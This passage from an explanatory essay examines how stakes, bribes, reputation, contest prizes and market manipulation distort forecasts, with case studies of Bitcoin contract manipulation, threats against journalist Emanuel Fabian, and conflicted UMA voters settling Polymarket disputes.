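The slope is how strongly spending responds to the average forecast, here $100 million for a rise from 0 to 100%. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no system of payments and decisions can guarantee an error smaller than this, up to constant factors, and that no finite budget removes the error. When spending is a linear function of the average forecast, as here, or one of certain piecewise linear functions, their mechanism comes close to the limit by concentrating payments where the decision is most sensitive to the forecasts.

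Under the formula, consulting more experts helps only if the newcomers have smaller stakes. If twenty experts share the same $1 million and each earns a tenth of a cent per dollar, both b and k halve and the exaggeration is still five points.

Bribes are easier to deter than existing stakes because the briber has to pay for them. In the model, a construction company offers each expert a share of whatever the city spends, so it also pays for spending that would have happened anyway. If the company earns ten cents on each dollar the city spends on the barrier, bribing the ten experts is worthwhile only when an honest forecast would lead the city to spend less than about $50 million. Raising the accuracy budget to $5 million lowers that threshold to about $10 million. But if the company could pay only for the extra spending, it would avoid most of this cost.

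### Reputations and prizes

Professional forecasters also care about looking able. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses how this affects their forecasts. Suppose everybody expects the economy to grow by 2%, and one forecaster has private evidence pointing to 4%. If the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume the forecast is honest will work out that the private evidence pointed to 4%, and will later judge the forecaster by how close 4% was to actual growth. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, and so would like clients to think the evidence pointed to 3%, which they will if the forecast is 2.5%.

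A forecaster whom clients trust completely will shift forecasts towards the consensus. Once clients understand this, the forecaster can credibly report only rough information, such as whether the evidence was above or below expectations. A reader who sees twenty forecasts close to the consensus can't tell how much private evidence they reflect.

Contests with a single prize instead encourage forecasters to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters compete over one event. One believes its chance is 80%, and the other believes it is 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. By reporting 95% instead, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens, which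 that forecaster thinks is 80% likely.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, held on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. He explained that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the forecasts most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest whose winner depends only on the forecasts and outcomes cannot always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which each contestant's chance of winning rises with their proper score. With two contestants, the chance can be (1 + own quadratic score − rival's quadratic score) / 2. The forecaster who believes 80% then has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

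The drawback is that luck almost entirely determines who wins the prize. Holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries makes the best forecaster more likely to win as the number of independent events grows. Witkowski and colleagues also mention research in which a simple average of exaggerated contest forecasts was more accurate than an average of honest ones. However, better methods of combining forecasts correct for the underconfidence of a simple average, and they can make good use of honest reports.

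*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes other distortions that forecasting websites create. On a site that ranks people by their average squared error, a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. On a site that compares forecasters with each other, someone who knows nothing about a question can improve their score by copying the average forecast. A reader might then count the copies as independent opinions.

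Comparing forecasters with one another also discourages them from sharing what they know, since a useful fact helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen suggest this is one reason most forecasts on the site Good Judgment Open had blank comments. Other users could still see the probabilities, so they could learn something from a confident forecast by someone with a good record.

### Do prediction markets correct manipulation?

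A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price serves as a probability. Someone who wants a candidate to look popular can buy contracts on that candidate to raise the price.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that someone who manipulates a prediction market subsidises the traders who know better. Suppose the evidence supports a price of 60 cents and a manipulator pushes it to 75. Anyone who has studied the evidence can sell contracts at 75 cents and expect to make 15 cents on each. If the manipulator buys 10,000 contracts at that price, the sellers can expect to make $1,500 in total. Under a scoring rule, nobody else can profit by correcting a forecaster who exaggerates.

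Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, summarise the evidence on price manipulation. In a 2009 model by Hanson and Oprea, a manipulator increases the reward for informed trading, which can make prices more accurate. In laboratory markets that Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran in 2006, other traders expected the manipulators' orders to be biased and discounted them, and prices were as accurate as before. Rhode and Strumpf found in 2008 that attempts to manipulate real markets had moved prices only briefly.

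All of this depends on informed traders noticing the error and having the money to correct it. A field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi suggests that they often don't. According to Wüthrich and colleagues, it found that manipulated prices can last for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders and little volume. The findings are compatible because a big election market offers large profits to anyone who finds a mistake, while the profit in a small market may not justify an hour's research. A reader should therefore check how much money is in a market before using its price, since manipulation that moves the price from 60 to 75 cents adds one bit of spurious evidence.

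A manipulator can also try to change what traders believe. In July 2017, an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan by 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, a drop of about one bit in log-odds, before recovering to 70 by the end of the day. Sempere and Lawsen quote a political scientist who suspected the poll was a hoax, meant partly to move the betting but mainly to fool journalists. The firm denied trying to move the market.

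### Traders who change the outcome

Hanson's argument assumes that traders can't affect the event. An employee who has bet that a product will be late could delay it. In a 2009 analysis by Shi and colleagues, cited by Wüthrich and colleagues, removing this temptation can cost an employer with n forecasters up to n times as much.

On Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, about $8 billion has been traded on decisions made by one person or a small group in an army, government or central bank, according to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). The best-known suspicious bets on Polymarket involve inside knowledge. In January 2026, an anonymous trader won $400,000 by betting on the fall of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro hours before American forces seized him. The following month, Israeli prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian with using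 classified information to place bets. Bets like these may be criminal, but they make the price a better forecast, and neither case shows that a bettor changed what happened.

There is stronger evidence that traders have changed the outcome of bets on Bitcoin. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. A trader who holds the contract can try to push the price above its starting level by buying Bitcoin just before the period ends. Contracts settled on an average of prices from many exchanges, but trading on the largest one, Binance, tends to move prices on the others.

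Dai and colleagues, from Stanford and Singapore Management University, studied Binance trading around those deadlines. After the launch, the net flow of orders in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%. The rise was almost four times as large when the contract's price was near 50 cents, where a small push matters most. In those periods, about a quarter of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news should have lasted.

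They then examined the 10% of periods with the most unusual final burst of trading. Normally, a side priced at 90 cents or more just before the deadline lost 1% of the time, which is odds of 99 to 1 in its favor. When a late burst went against it, it lost 34% of the time, which is odds of about 2 to 1 in its favor.

Informed traders can't correct this sort of manipulation by betting against it, because the manipulator has changed the result they are trying to predict. Ordinary hedging doesn't explain it well either, because someone who had sold the contract might buy Bitcoin to limit their risk, but would have little reason to do so once one side was almost certain to win.

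Dai and colleagues identify 821 likely manipulators, out of some 243,000 accounts, who made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods over two months. Small traders lost $7.6 million in the same periods. These profits are weaker evidence of manipulation than the order flow, because the researchers selected the accounts by their winnings, and some accounts would have won by luck.

Polymarket's response to the study provided a test. A first version of the study appeared on 30 June, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. From 14 August, Polymarket settled the contracts on Bitcoin's average price over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The accounts that Dai and colleagues had flagged in the 79 days before the change made $7.4 million in suspicious periods during those days, but $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Their profits would also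 have fallen if they had merely been lucky before, but the unusual trading largely disappeared too, and the bursts that remained no longer helped the side they favoured.

Making the contract longer also seems to work. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts had the same settlement rule, but final trading rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on Bitcoin's price.

### A journalist's report worth $900,000

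Most bets depend on someone's account of what happened, and bettors can pressure that person. On 10 March 2026, during a war between Israel and Iran, the journalist Emanuel Fabian reported in The Times of Israel that a missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh and hurt nobody. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles didn't count under its rules, so people who had bet on "no" needed the explosion to have been caused by debris from an interception.

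*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Strangers wrote to Fabian asking for a correction. Someone circulated a forged email in which Fabian seemed to agree to make it. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian to change the report. A man calling himself Haim then sent messages that mentioned Fabian's family. He said he would lose $900,000 and threatened to spend at least that much to "finish" Fabian.

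Fabian kept the report as it was, went to the police and published the messages. Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and said it would pass their details to the authorities. Fabian admitted that he had considered giving in because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else, which is what makes such a source vulnerable. When he wrote the report, he had no stake in whether the missile had been intercepted. The bettors later tried to give him one with threats and money, which a reader of the original article could not have foreseen.

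Only about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, but traders bet another $7 million while Polymarket's users argued over the result, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). By then, traders were betting more on how a vote would go than on what had hit the ground.

### Judges who have placed bets

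Polymarket leaves disputed results to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Anyone can propose a result by putting up a deposit, and the result stands unless somebody challenges it. After two challenges, UMA holders vote, with one vote per token. Voters on the losing side lose some of their tokens to the winners.

The forfeits reward voters for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. If the truth is obvious, voters can expect each other to choose it. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of these markets, points out that they may be afraid to do so when a large holder visibly backs the wrong answer. In October 2025, the five largest accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes.

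*Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for Barron's, describes a $12 million Polymarket market on whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump said that he had, but Chinese state media did not confirm it. On 29 March, a voter with about 10% of the votes that would settle the market announced a "yes" vote, and the price climbed to 96.5% although there was no fresh news. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as "no". The 96.5% price was a forecast of the vote rather than the probability that Trump and Xi had talked.

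Many of the voters have money on the result. In a random sample of 50 disputed markets, Devor found voters with active bets in 36. In every case they voted for the side they had bet on. A Wall Street Journal analysis found at least one such voter in only about a fifth of disputes. The Journal also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, according to Chepkova (2026) in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*.

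Perfect agreement between bets and votes doesn't prove bias, because people bet on what they believe and honest voters would show the same agreement. Detecting bias would require comparing these votes with those of people who had seen the same evidence but had no bets. Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. Polymarket argued that the forfeits deter false votes whatever bets a voter holds. That can't be true in general, since a voter may have far more money in the bet than in tokens, and a voter who expects to be in the majority would not expect to forfeit anything.

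UMA's other defence is that buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than a fraud could earn. In May 2026 all UMA tokens were worth about $46 million, so the 65% needed to pass a vote would have cost about $30 million at that price. The Defiant (2026) reports on two larger disputed markets, an $85 million one on whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin and a $237 million one on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky had worn a suit. No single trader could have won those sums, and buying so many tokens would raise their price. But large holders already have the tokens, so they only need to place a bet.

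Some settlements have been wrong. In March 2025, a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April went from 9% to 100% and settled as "yes", although there was no agreement. Users suspected a large UMA holder of swaying the vote. CoinDesk (2025) reported that Polymarket called the result unexpected but refused refunds. In another case, Polymarket refunded traders after deciding that the voters had been wrong.

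Disputes are rare, and most don't suggest fraud. Polymarket says that 0.21% of its markets led to a vote in the year to May 2026. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) classified 3,323 challenged cases and found that voters had ruled 54% of them "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed it. The chance of a corrupt settlement is therefore small for a typical market. The risk matters most for vaguely worded contracts with a lot of money at stake, which are also the contracts people are most likely to quote.

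### Separating the judge from the bet

The obvious reform is to stop people from judging their own bets, as Gujarat stopped factories from choosing their own auditors. Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, decides all its own results and tries to prevent disputes by wording its contracts carefully. Polymarket's newer American platform doesn't use UMA either, though *Whether Is Not When* (2026) shows that UMA holders were still deciding disputes on the main platform in autumn 2026. Users can still disagree with results decided by the exchange. Kalshi's users complained in March 2026 when it declined to pay out on bets that Iran's Ayatollah Khamenei would lose power, citing its policy against bets on a person's death.

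One UMA voter, known as Scout, admitted to voting on contracts he had bet on and told the Journal that the only alternative was voters who knew nothing about the subject. Medical journals had the same difficulty when they tried to avoid conflicted authors. But judging whether two presidents spoke takes far less specialised knowledge than reviewing heart drugs, so the exchange should find it easier to hire people without bets. A rule against voting on one's own bets would be harder to enforce while voters are anonymous, because a trader could bet from one account and vote from another.

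*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes that AI systems settle the clear cases and pass difficult ones to people. An AI system has no bet in the market, but it still depends on published reports. Someone who wanted to change its answer could try to influence the journalist, as Fabian's correspondents did.

Other proposals reduce the stake itself. After the threats against Fabian, Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban betting on sensitive government operations. Wüthrich and colleagues also cite a 2017 paper by Freeman and others, which found that if each person's betting is capped, suitable payments can make the people who decide the result report it truthfully. An exchange would have to enforce that cap on people rather than accounts, so it would again need to know who its traders are.
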